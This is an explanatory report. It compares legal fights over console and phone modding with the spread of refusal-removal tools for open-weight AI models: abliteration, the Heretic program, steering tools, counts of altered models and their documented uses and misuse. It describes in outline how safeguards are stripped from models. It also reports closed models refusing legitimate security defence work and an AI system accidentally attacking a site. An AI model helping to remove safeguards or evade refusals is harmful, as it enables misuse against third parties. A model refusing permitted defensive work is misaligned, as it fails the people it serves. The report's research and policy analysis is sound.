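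The Librarian rejected console jailbreaking again in 2015, according to The TMCA's *New Exemptions to the DMCA*. In 2018 even a request to allow console repairs failed. Kyle Wiens of the repair company iFixit, whom bit-tech (2018) quoted, complained that he had asked only for the ability to pair a replacement disc drive with an existing console. Owners got that three years later. (The Office also turned down an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems in 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported.)

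This difference between phones and consoles looks set to continue. In October 2026, the Register of Copyrights announced that she intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption until 2030 except the one for medical device repair, which faces opposition, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The only petition in the Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* that covers jailbreaking a console is for preserving old games.

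### Sony v. Hotz

Sony sued George Hotz on 11 January 2011, shortly after he published the PlayStation 3's root key. It accused him of violating the DMCA and computer crime laws, among other things, and named two members of fail0verflow as co-defendants. The court ordered Hotz to take down his posts about the hack. It also let Sony impound his hard drives and demand records from PayPal and his web host, according to Game Developer.

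Hotz denied the allegations and argued that a court in California had no authority over him because he lived in New Jersey. The two sides settled before the court decided that point. The United States District Court's *Final Judgment Upon Consent and Permanent Injunction* (2011) banned him for life from breaking the security of any Sony product or distributing tools for doing so. Knowingly linking to a website that mainly offered such tools also counted as distribution. Each violation would cost him $10,000, up to a limit of $250,000 for distributing a tool. The judgment did not order him to pay damages for what he had already done, and each side paid its own legal costs.

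Sony's general counsel, Riley Russell, said the company had sued George Hotz "to protect our intellectual property and our consumers" and believed the settlement achieved this, according to PlayStation Blog's *Settlement in George Hotz Case* (2011). The settlement may well have kept Hotz away from Sony's products, but it came too late to protect games from piracy. The Next Web's *Sony Settles Case with PS3 Hacker Geohot* (2011) reported on the day of the announcement that many people considered removing his material futile because the methods had already spread across the internet.

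Evidence from the 2012 exemption hearings supports that view. EFF described a "large community" of jailbreakers for all three major consoles, though it was seeking an exemption and had a reason to make the community sound large. But the console makers, who opposed the exemption, submitted advertisements for jailbreaking services that included a library of pirated games in the price. Both sides therefore agreed that people were still modding consoles and that others were still selling the means to do it. Sony's March 2011 software update probably did more to contain the damage than the lawsuit.

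In April 2011, the lawsuit also led the hacker collective Anonymous to attack Sony's websites in protest. Later that month, intruders stole data on about 77 million PlayStation Network accounts, although nobody has shown that they were retaliating for the lawsuit.

### Prosecuting people who modded for money

Matthew Crippen, a student in California, modified Xbox 360s for a fee. In 2009 federal prosecutors charged him under the DMCA over two consoles, and he faced up to ten years in prison. When his trial opened in December 2010, the judge criticised the prosecutors at length. An investigator for the Entertainment Software Association then testified that he had seen Crippen test a console with a pirated game, a claim the defence had never heard before. The prosecutors dropped the case soon afterwards, which showed how hard it was to convict a small operator.

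Team Xecuter, which sold chips and software for playing copied games on the Nintendo Switch, was a much larger target. Prosecutors charged three people in 2020. One was Gary Bowser, a Canadian who had maintained the group's websites. He pleaded guilty and received a 40-month prison sentence in February 2022. He agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in the criminal case and another $10 million in a civil one. He had earned about $320,000 from the group over seven years, so Nintendo is unlikely to collect most of the money. The other two, from France and China, had not appeared before the American court when it sentenced him.

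Nintendo and the prosecutors wanted the sentence to deter others. Team Xecuter stopped updating its products after the arrests, which left customers with software that would not work with later Switch updates. But by 2021 other manufacturers were selling copies of its chip under the name HWFLY, and in 2023 hobbyists published a design that did the same job with a general-purpose chip costing a few dollars. Volunteers had maintained free modding software for the Switch all along, and the prosecution did not affect that work.

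Some sellers were not deterred either. In March 2024, two years after Bowser's sentence, Nintendo asked Ryan Daly, who ran Modded Hardware, to stop. According to Nintendo, he agreed but carried on. Nintendo sued that summer, and in 2025 he accepted a $2 million judgment.

Nintendo's fastest success was against Yuzu, a free emulator that let people play Switch games on a PC. Users did not have to modify their PCs, but Yuzu needed secret keys from a Switch to decrypt the games. Nintendo sued the company behind it, Tropic Haze, in February 2024. It argued that this decryption made Yuzu a circumvention tool, and alleged that people had downloaded a new Zelda game more than a million times before its release. Within about a week, Tropic Haze agreed to pay $2.4 million and stop work on Yuzu and Citra, its emulator for an older Nintendo console.

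Yuzu's code was open, so other programmers continued it under new names, much as volunteers turned CyanogenMod into LineageOS. In May 2024 the code-hosting site GitHub removed more than 8,500 copies at Nintendo's request. The developers of Ryujinx, the main rival emulator, stopped that October after Nintendo contacted its lead programmer. But new versions of both programs were circulating in 2025. Nintendo had broken up the original teams, which matters because emulators need skilled work to keep up with new games. Nobody seems to have counted how many people use the successors, so it is unclear whether the settlement reduced piracy.

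Suing a supplier had more effect than suing Hotz, at least for a time, because Team Xecuter's and Yuzu's users depended on continuing updates, whereas Hotz had already published everything useful when Sony sued him. But other people could copy both suppliers' products, which reduced this advantage.

### Did the threat of a lawsuit deter anyone?

In *Unbalanced Interests* (2026), Weinberg counted 34 lawsuits in the years before October 2024 in which copyright owners made a claim under section 1201, the ban on circumvention. Only 12 had much to do with the law's original purpose, and all 12 also alleged ordinary copyright infringement, so the plaintiffs could have sued without section 1201. Six other suits involved video games, and four of those were against people who made or distributed cheating software. None of the suits he describes was against an owner who had simply modified a console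 or a phone.

Weinberg concludes that the ban on circumvention does little for copyright owners and makes everyone else spend thousands of hours working on exemptions. That seems fair as a judgement on litigation, but a small number of lawsuits could mean either that the law deterred people or that copyright owners didn't bother to enforce it. He also counted only claims about the act of circumvention, whereas the cases against sellers rest mainly on the separate ban on supplying tools.

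Jailbreaking a phone has been legal in the United States since 2010, but hardly anyone does it now. Modding a console to play games has never had an exemption, yet people kept doing it on most consoles that had an easy tool. If legal risk had been the main influence on owners, the opposite should have happened. This rough comparison can't isolate the law's effect, because Apple improved the iPhone's security and copied the best modifications over the same period. It does suggest that the law mattered less to owners than having a tool and a reason to use it.

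The law may have had more influence on respectable businesses. A large electronics chain had good reason not to stock modchips, and that alone would have kept many casual buyers from getting them. This is plausible, but no study seems to have tested it.

### A European test of proportionality

European law also protects locks on copyrighted works, but the Court of Justice of the European Union limited that protection in *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014). PC Box, an Italian company, sold Nintendo consoles with independent software that worked only after the owner installed a device to get past Nintendo's lock. PC Box said that customers wanted to play music and films, and that the lock blocked these as well as pirated games.

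The court ruled that the law could cover a console's lock, but only if proportionate to the aim of preventing infringement. It said national judges should ask whether a different lock could protect the games equally well while interfering less with lawful uses, and what that lock would cost. They should also look at how people used the modding devices in practice, including how often they used them to infringe copyright.

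This test is sensible because it relies on evidence of how the devices are used instead of the seller's description of them. In 2015 the court in Milan applied it and ruled for Nintendo against PC Box, finding the devices unlawful. No one has published a measurement of how the ruling affected sales of such devices in Italy or elsewhere in Europe.

### How a rule about radar locked home routers

Other rules on modding are meant to protect people who don't own the device. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates anything that transmits radio signals, including home routers. Some Wi-Fi channels share frequencies with the weather radar that airports use to detect dangerous winds. A router with altered software could keep transmitting on those channels while the radar is using them, or use more power than the rules allow.

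In 2014 the FCC required manufacturers to secure the software that controls a router's radio on the band the rule covered. In guidance issued in March 2015, it went further and asked them how they prevented owners from installing third-party firmware, naming DD-WRT as an example. After protests the FCC said it had not meant to ban such firmware, and it removed the reference that November. But the radio settings were often part of the same firmware as everything else, so the easiest way to comply was to lock all of it. TP-Link did this to routers it sold in the United States in 2016. Linksys instead separated the radio settings on its WRT models, which met the FCC's aim and still let owners replace the rest of the firmware.

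In August 2016 TP-Link paid $200,000 to settle an FCC investigation. The company had sold routers with a setting that let owners exceed the legal power limit, so the violation came from TP-Link's own software rather than from modding. TP-Link also agreed to work with chip makers and open-source developers on ways to allow third-party firmware without breaking the radio rules. The FCC was trying to reverse a side effect of its own rule, the blocking of third-party firmware. OpenWrt now supports many TP-Link routers, but volunteers do much of that work, and it is unclear how much the settlement contributed.

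It is also unclear whether the rule protected the radar. The FCC does not seem to have published figures for interference from modified home routers before or after the rule, and its early enforcement cases mostly concerned outdoor equipment run by wireless internet companies. The rule visibly burdened router owners, and nobody has measured its benefit, although a single failure near a runway could be serious enough to justify some precaution.

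### Diesel trucks

The harm from modified diesel trucks is much better documented. Modern diesel pickups have filters and catalysts that clean the exhaust, and software that checks that they work. Owners removed the filters and catalysts to get more power or better mileage, or to avoid expensive repairs. The US Clean Air Act bans both tampering with these emission controls and selling parts that defeat them, much like the two bans in section 1201. The copyright exemption for vehicles gives no protection against the Act.

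In November 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that owners had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups over the previous decade, about 15% of those originally fitted with them. It calculated that over their lifetimes these trucks would emit 570,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides, as much as adding more than 9 million properly working trucks to the roads, or about 16 for each modified truck. The EPA based its estimate on evidence from its investigations of sellers, so the figure probably leaves out trucks modified with parts from companies the agency had not investigated.

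The EPA mainly pursued sellers. In fiscal years 2020 through 2023 it concluded 172 civil cases, with $55.5 million in penalties, and 17 criminal cases. In 2024 one large seller, Rudy's Performance Parts, and its owner agreed to pay about $10 million in fines and penalties. These actions took some major suppliers out of the market but did not repair trucks already modified. The EPA has not published a later estimate of tampering comparable to the one from 2020, so it is unknown whether tampering fell.

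Federal policy has since become more lenient. In August 2025 the EPA urged manufacturers to change their software so that trucks would no longer lose power suddenly when the exhaust-cleaning system ran out of fluid or developed a fault. This removed one reason for tampering, just as Apple had removed reasons to jailbreak by copying popular jailbreak features. In November President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a mechanic who had served part of a one-year sentence for disabling the controls on hundreds of trucks. In January 2026 the Justice Department announced it would no longer bring criminal charges for tampering with the on-board systems that monitor emissions, although civil penalties remained possible. Sellers now mainly risk fines, which a profitable business may be able to treat as a cost.

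## How fast have steering and refusal-removal tools spread?

Researchers published a simple way to remove a model's refusals in June 2024, and a program that automates the work followed in November 2025. By early 2026, people had uploaded thousands of altered models to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Steering tools have also become much easier to use, but there is almost no evidence on how many people use them.

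### Steering tools leave the laboratory

The early steering tools were for researchers who could program. TransformerLens, from 2022, lets programmers read and change a model's activations, but they have to write the steering code themselves. In a March 2026 paper, Miehling and colleagues name ten earlier tools that work on activations, half of them from 2025 or 2026. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that people are now building these tools faster.

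Newer tools are much easier to use. *saklas*, by the programmer a9lim, has a web page for adjusting a model's behaviour and, according to its documentation, runs comfortably on a MacBook. It comes with 26 ready-made traits, including calmness, formality, humour and refusal. For anything else, the user names a concept, such as "angry" or "bacterium", and the software generates the contrasting examples.

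In May 2026, DwarfStar 4 included steering in a program that people would install anyway to run a strong model at home. Goedecke called the first version very rudimentary because it did little more than adjust how wordy answers were. He thought programmers had made little use of steering partly because, until recently, no open-weight model was good enough to be worth the trouble.

Goedecke also wondered whether people would rush to extract a library of adjustable features from each popular new model, as they already rush to compress it. He expected to learn within six months whether steering had practical uses, and that period ended in November. People do now rush to alter popular new models, but the alteration found in the records is refusal removal.

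General steering would be hard to see even if it were common, because it happens on the user's own computer and doesn't produce an altered model that someone might upload. Neither Miehling and colleagues nor the documentation for *saklas* gives user numbers. People share ready-made steering vectors on Hugging Face, including a set for creative writing, so a researcher could at least count those. The figures for refusal removal also miss anyone who steers a model away from refusing without editing its weights.

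### Automating refusal removal

Abliteration spread among hobbyists after Arditi and colleagues published their method. Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to Michigan Public.

Much of that growth followed the November 2025 release of Heretic, a free program by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann. It automates abliteration and can finish in a few minutes. In the NPR report carried by Michigan Public, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that the job used to require a senior employee at a leading AI lab, and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. He sells protection against this, and a $400 laptop could handle only a small model, but he is right that the job now takes much less skill.

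Weidmann objects to a few large companies deciding what a model may say. According to NPR's report, he was working to keep his tool available even if hosting sites removed abliterated models. Someone with a political motive may be more persistent than the early iPhone jailbreakers, who worked mainly for fun and credit.

As Tse and colleagues expected, ordinary users can download a model that somebody else has altered instead of editing one themselves. This was an easy option well before Heretic came out. Heretic mainly increased the number of people who could produce such models.

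### Who makes altered models, and who copies them?

The most detailed study of this supply came out in September 2026. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face for 55 terms associated with refusal removal, including Chinese and Japanese ones. The company, which works on AI security, also went through everything that 15 known prolific producers had published. This turned up 17,727 candidates, dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 comprised:

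- 3,471 original altered models
- 8,164 repackaged copies, which third parties had compressed or converted to run on ordinary hardware
- 547 merges, which blend an altered model with another model
- 178 datasets for removing refusals

No one checked a sample of GPT-5's sorting, so its error rate is unknown. The keyword search also misses models whose publishers don't advertise what they did. The study leaves out private copies and other hosting sites, such as China's ModelScope, so the true total is probably higher. But it may count some models more than once, because it counts repositories, the folders in which people publish models, and two repositories can contain the same weights.

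The effect of Heretic is visible despite these limits. Producers published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The cumulative number of producers rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055, and the rate of new producers rose from about 29 a month to more than 90.

The timing strongly suggests that Heretic caused much of the increase. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, which was 55.5% of that month's originals. The other 106 or so originals were slightly more than the earlier monthly average, so Heretic seems to have added to the supply instead of just replacing older methods.

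Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, which would leave roughly 150 a month from other methods, well above the earlier average of 89 a month for all methods combined. Some of those 150 may be Heretic models whose publishers didn't say so, since about a fifth of all the originals carry no sign of how they were made. The average of 89 also covers nearly two years, so if output was already growing during that time, the jump at the end was smaller than the difference between the two averages.

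Most producers (61%) published only one altered model, while 22 accounts made 31% of the originals. Heretic's users were more likely to publish again, with just under half stopping at one. The company searched the work of 15 producers in full, which may make the supply look slightly more concentrated than it is. But an earlier study, Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), found a similar pattern, with the top 5% of producers making 60% of the models.

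Producers seem to alter whatever is popular. Models of Chinese origin rose from 1% of new uploads in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has stayed near half since. Most come from Alibaba's Qwen family, and 10a Labs attributes the change to Qwen's wide use rather than a preference for Chinese models.

An altered model, as first released, is often too big for an ordinary computer. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from about 16 GB to about 4 GB. Repackagers round the weights and convert the files into formats that popular programs can read.

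Repackaging is much more concentrated than editing. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies, and the largest alone made 36%. That account takes requests from the public, so its output partly reflects what people want to run. Another has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and altered models are incidental to its work. Only 24% of producers also repackage models.

The study found an average of 2.4 copies per original, but the number varied widely. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies from one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. Without that producer, the average falls to about two.

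### Easy installation came before easy removal

10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 programs that include an altered model, recommend one or use one by default. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were programs for processing documents.

The company classed 411 of these programs, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. Its definition covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a lot of erotic fiction. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous and had no category for harmless programs. Only nine of the 1,643 were dedicated malware generators. The 25% figure therefore roughly measures what developers said they were building, but is a poor guide to how much harm the programs do.

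Few of the programs seem to be popular. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, an average of seven each. Just 109 programs, all built on one producer's models, had 4,264 of those stars. Some may still reach people who never visit GitHub. For example, 110 mention the messaging app Telegram, where a user can chat with an altered model without installing one.

Developers were publishing about 30 such programs a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before Heretic came out. 10a Labs links it to Ollama rather than to Heretic. Ollama is a free program that downloads models from its own library and runs them on the user's computer. The instructions for 43% of the programs mention Ollama, and 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face.

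New programs multiplied before Heretic made refusal removal easy, so refusal removal probably wasn't the bottleneck. Developers mostly didn't need the newest altered models, and 30% of the programs use a single family of them, mainly because Ollama's library includes it. Most developers apparently found it harder to get an altered model to run, which repackagers and Ollama made easier. Cydia did something similar for owners of jailbroken iPhones.

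This argument has a gap because the study doesn't compare these programs with ones built on unaltered open-weight models. AI coding tools were making all kinds of software quicker to write in 2025, so both groups may have grown at the same rate. The data also end about four months after Heretic's release, a short time for a larger supply of models to affect the programs built on them. The Ollama figures are firmer evidence because they come from the developers' own instructions and don't depend on timing.

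10a Labs calls repackaging the narrowest point in the supply, but it may be harder to interrupt than that suggests. The biggest accounts dominate because they have automated the work and run it at scale. They have no special knowledge, and free software can do the same conversion. One of the three largest accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies of its models remain available elsewhere.

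### Three days for GLM-5.3

The quickest well-documented case is GLM-5.3, a large model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights to harden it first, because it had become better than planned at finding security flaws. Z.AI published the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

On 31 August, three days later, a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration launched a paid service running GLM-5.3 with many of its refusals removed. The company advertises AI that "doesn't say no" (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that altered copies anyone could download also appeared within days, but doesn't give a date. The first altered copy therefore took at most three days to appear.

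Anthropic's researchers removed the model's refusals themselves while preparing their report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). According to Vonk, this took about 2,200 hours of graphics-processor time, or roughly $4,400. Refusals of clearly harmful requests fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no drop in scores on science questions. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200.

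Those sums are hundreds of times the $5 that Arditi and colleagues estimated for a model with 70 billion weights. The gap between Anthropic's two figures suggests that it spent much of the money on trial and error. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and keeps its own weights private, so it had some reason to make the job look cheap. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, a small company could afford it, and once one person or company has paid for it, others can copy the result.

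Running GLM-5.3 is harder than altering it. The model needs at least 217 GB of memory, according to KIberblick, far more than most home computers have. A repackaged copy doesn't help much with a model this large, so most people who want to use an altered version will have to rent hardware or pay a service to run it.

Paid services remove that obstacle, but they also restore some of the control that is lost when people download a model. A spokesperson for Abliteration told Wright that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. Like any host, the company could also monitor its customers' requests and close their accounts. That decision is up to the company, which markets its models as refusing very little.

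Venice.ai, an older service, offers 144 models, including both mainstream ones such as Claude and Gemini and altered ones. It paid the maker of a popular family of altered models to produce one based on a model from the French company Mistral, and hobbyists then published 73 repackaged copies of it. Venice.ai also rents out a model altered with Heretic, and charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its altered models. 10a Labs concludes that commercial services and hobbyists depend on the same supply. These accounts don't include customer numbers for either service, so the commercial market could be anywhere from very small to large.

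### How many altered models are there?

Published counts range from about 6,000 to about 12,000, mostly because the studies counted different things. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counted models by their tags. Sokhansanj examined Hugging Face repositories in 2025. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) started from a small set of known examples and used machine learning to find similar ones.

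| Count | Date | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models that Hugging Face lists as abliterated |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models tagged abliterated, uncensored or heretic |
| Sokhansanj | 2025 | 8,608 | Uncensored models in Hugging Face repositories |
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | About 11,000 | Models that machine learning identified as uncensored |
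| 10a Labs, everything | To March 2026 | 12,360 | Originals, repackaged copies, merges and datasets |
| 10a Labs, originals only | To March 2026 | 3,471 | Altered models without the copies |

The counts based on labels are lower because they miss models whose publishers didn't use the expected words. A July search for three labels found only slightly more models than a May search for one, so the two searches probably worked differently. Two thirds of the higher 10a Labs total consists of repackaged copies. The best estimates are that people had altered and published models about 3,500 times by March 2026, and that someone could find about 12,000 altered files. Both numbers will have risen since.

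Models labeled "uncensored" may still refuse requests. Sokhansanj found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so they refused or failed to answer about a quarter.

All of these numbers are small compared with the total number of models on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models there. By September 2026 there were more than 3 million, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). The 12,360 repositories equal about 0.7% of the first figure and 0.4% of the second.

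Those percentages make altered models look rarer than they are, because most hosted models have no refusals to remove. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data, for instance, only detects explicit images. Many others are experiments that hardly anyone uses. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that only 851,000 of 1.88 million models had been downloaded at least 200 times. Even if all 12,360 repositories were in that group, they would make up only about 1.5% of it. The share among chat models, which would be the most useful figure, is unknown.

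People who publish altered models are even rarer. Huang puts the number of Hugging Face users at more than 18 million, so the 1,055 known producers are about one in 17,000. As with jailbreaking, a very small group makes the modifications that others use.

### Why downloads don't count users

Hugging Face's download counts don't measure how many people use altered models, because software makes many of the downloads. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, which automatically downloads a small, outdated model whenever its developers test new code. Gpt-oss-120b's three million downloads a month therefore don't mean that it has three million users.

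Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, used its internal records to correct for part of this. They counted at most one download per user per day, and for some analyses they excluded models more than a year old, which automatic processes tend to keep downloading. In the corrected figures, someone who downloads a model on five different days still counts as five downloads. Outsiders have only the public counts, which are less precise.

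Download counts can also understate the number of users. A company can download an altered model once and serve it to thousands of customers. People can also share copies with each other or get them through Ollama's library, and Hugging Face's figures include neither. Nobody knows whether overcounting or undercounting is larger, so a download count can't serve as a minimum or a maximum for the number of users.

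Flurry could estimate how many iPhones were jailbroken because its software ran inside apps on the phones. A program that runs models locally could in principle report which model its user had loaded, but many people run models locally to keep what they do private.

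## What are models without refusals used for, and what harm has followed?

People use the new tools to remove refusals, and by March 2026 they had published about 3,500 altered models on Hugging Face. It is much less clear how people use these models, but the most common uses that outsiders can see are general chat, adult role-play and fiction. Hacking is much less common. The public record of harm consists of a handful of cases, most of which are based on what somebody wrote online.

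Almost all of this evidence concerns altered models. Steering leaves no file for researchers to find, so nobody can say what share of its users reduce refusals rather than adjust the model's tone.

### From published models to actual uses

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt so far to connect uncensored models with their uses. The researchers collected 17,104 models that were on Hugging Face in July 2025, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored". Many publishers say little about what they did to a model, so the researchers traced each one to the older models and datasets it came from. One model's page, for example, did not mention safeguards but listed a training dataset full of harmful content. A classifier trained on 2,436 models of known status then labelled 11,598 of the collection as uncensored.

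To check these labels, the researchers sent 55 harmful requests to 106 models. Uncensored models answered 69% of the requests without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23% for the other models. The 69% figure is close to the 74% compliance that Sokhansanj found.

The study's download figures are less alarming than they look because Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, even if nobody removed its refusals. Mistral 7B, which its developer published without any moderation, had almost 20 million downloads. Seven of the ten most downloaded models are original releases from Mistral or from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and they account for about 40% of the downloads of all 11,598 models. About 92% of the models had no more than 10,000 downloads each, and software rather than people makes many downloads.

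Applications are better evidence of use, because somebody had to decide what the model was for. Lin and colleagues identified the underlying models of 65 out of 853 websites that advertised uncensored AI, and 52 of those 65 websites used at least one uncensored open-weight model. They also found 229 programs on GitHub that used one. The table lists the main uses they counted as malicious. A model or website can appear in several rows.

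| Use | Models advertising it (of 11,598) | Websites (of 52) | GitHub programs (of 229) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult role-play | 3,446 | 37 | 11 |
| Adult stories | 2,369 | 8 | 3 |
| Hacking or malicious code | 413 | 10 | 0 |

Another 807 models are advertised for "unrestricted coding", a term too vague to identify a specific use. Most of the websites (71%) also offered closed models or models with their safeguards intact, so the table can't show how much people used the uncensored ones.

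Lin and colleagues treat all three rows as cybercrime, which is too broad, because erotic fiction about adults doesn't harm people the way malware does. But some of the role-play was much worse. Muah.AI, a role-play site with more than 14,000 active users, hosted prompts associated with child sexual abuse. When the site began to remove them, some users found ways around its rules. The researchers found 183 accounts whose owners said they had paid for the service, and consider that number a minimum.

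Most of the GitHub programs were harmless, with purposes such as processing documents, running voice assistants and giving medical advice. The researchers classed 14 of them, or 6%, as malicious. 10a Labs later put the share at 25%, using its own broad definition.

Lin and colleagues searched three criminal forums for the names of uncensored models and collected 16,106 listings, but only 32 were about such models. Twenty of those promoted applications, and in the other 12 experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for criminal chatbots. WormGPT, one of the best-known criminal chatbots, was advertised as running on GPT-J, an early EleutherAI model that had no refusals to remove.

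The forum search would have missed private channels and anyone who did not name the model. The study also ended before Heretic came out, having found 548 abliterated models and 1,620 made by training. Abliterated models now outnumber the others on Hugging Face, according to research that Michigan Public cites, but nobody has repeated the study of applications to see whether the models' uses have changed too.

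### Ordinary reasons to want fewer refusals

Fiction is an obvious use for models without refusals. A crime novelist may want a convincing murderer, and a model that keeps interrupting the story with refusals is little help. Refusals also get in the way of specialised work. Lin and colleagues point out that models are more likely to refuse questions about medicine, coding and security because these involve sensitive knowledge. They found 390 models for medical advice or anatomy, almost as many as for offensive security.

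The clearest case of a refusal doing damage comes from security. In 2026 an OpenAI system accidentally attacked Hugging Face, according to *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Closed models failed to help Hugging Face defend itself, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. The letter's author describes a similar experience when the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flagged a request to scan a program for security flaws. Another letter from the company, *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, concludes from the Hugging Face case that open models make defence easier.

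This supports publishing weights more than removing refusals, since the standard GLM-5.2 already refuses little of this kind of work. But it shows that a person who wants a model to stop refusing may be trying to prevent a crime.

Some of the people most worried about altered models also see uses for them. Noam Schwartz, whose company sells protection against them, told NPR that they can help catch criminals and test security. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, said police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Moderation researchers also need them, because filters must be trained to recognise harmful text. Lin and colleagues compiled the answers from their tests into a benchmark for other researchers.

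People can change a model's style without changing its refusals, and the creative-writing vectors shared on Hugging Face suggest that some do.

### Documented misuse

In May 2026, Michigan Public carried an NPR report that listed individual cases. Several accounts on X reported using abliterated models to make pornography. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, one user wanted to get past a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic.

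None of these accounts describes a completed attack or a victim. The Islamic State supporter may have been boasting, and nobody has reported which model he used or whether its answers were right. The forum exchange shows that criminals know about Heretic, but not that the scammer used it. NPR notes that people have also used popular chatbots, with their safeguards in place, to plan mass violence and to make fake sexual images of children.

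Hunter worries more about models encouraging dangerous plans than about the information they provide. He told NPR that some abliterated models respond to talk of building a bomb with cheerful enthusiasm, which could push an isolated person further. A test that only counts dangerous facts in a model's answers would miss this harm. The harm is plausible, but Hunter was describing demonstrations, and NPR reports no case of it.

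Security companies have seen criminals show more interest in using AI for hacking than success at it. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. They used prompts and did not edit the model. He added that many of the AI-written exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) found in real attacks were still poor, because few criminals had the skill to use AI at scale. His remark about poor exploits is easier to believe because his company sells security services and would gain more from alarm than from reassurance.

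All of this evidence is thin, and it will probably stay thin because nobody logs private use. Cases come to light when users boast, hackers leak a website's data, or police examine a computer. Careful criminals will rarely be among them, and neither will harmless users, such as novelists who have a model write a convincing murderer and have no reason to report it. The known cases therefore can't show what proportion of use is harmful.

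### Why the stakes rise with each release

Removing a model's refusals gives the user access to all the abilities the model already has. In 2023 that might have meant writing a clumsy phishing email. It now includes finding software flaws and writing working exploits for them.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

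The two ends of the range come from two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, some easy enough for a data analyst and some requiring ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The other was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind.

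The simulated networks had no staff or software defending them, so they were easier to attack than a well-defended company's network. But AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are. The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

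The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, chose its own tests and also placed GLM-5.2's cyber abilities close to those of Opus 4.6 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. For a few months, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model that no company monitors. A shorter gap leaves less time for repairs, even if open-weight models never catch up.

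### How capable is GLM-5.3?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic considered it the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match that jump in capability. GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.AI published at the end of August after a two-week delay, came close on several tests.

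The main comparison uses ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026). The difference is small enough to be chance.

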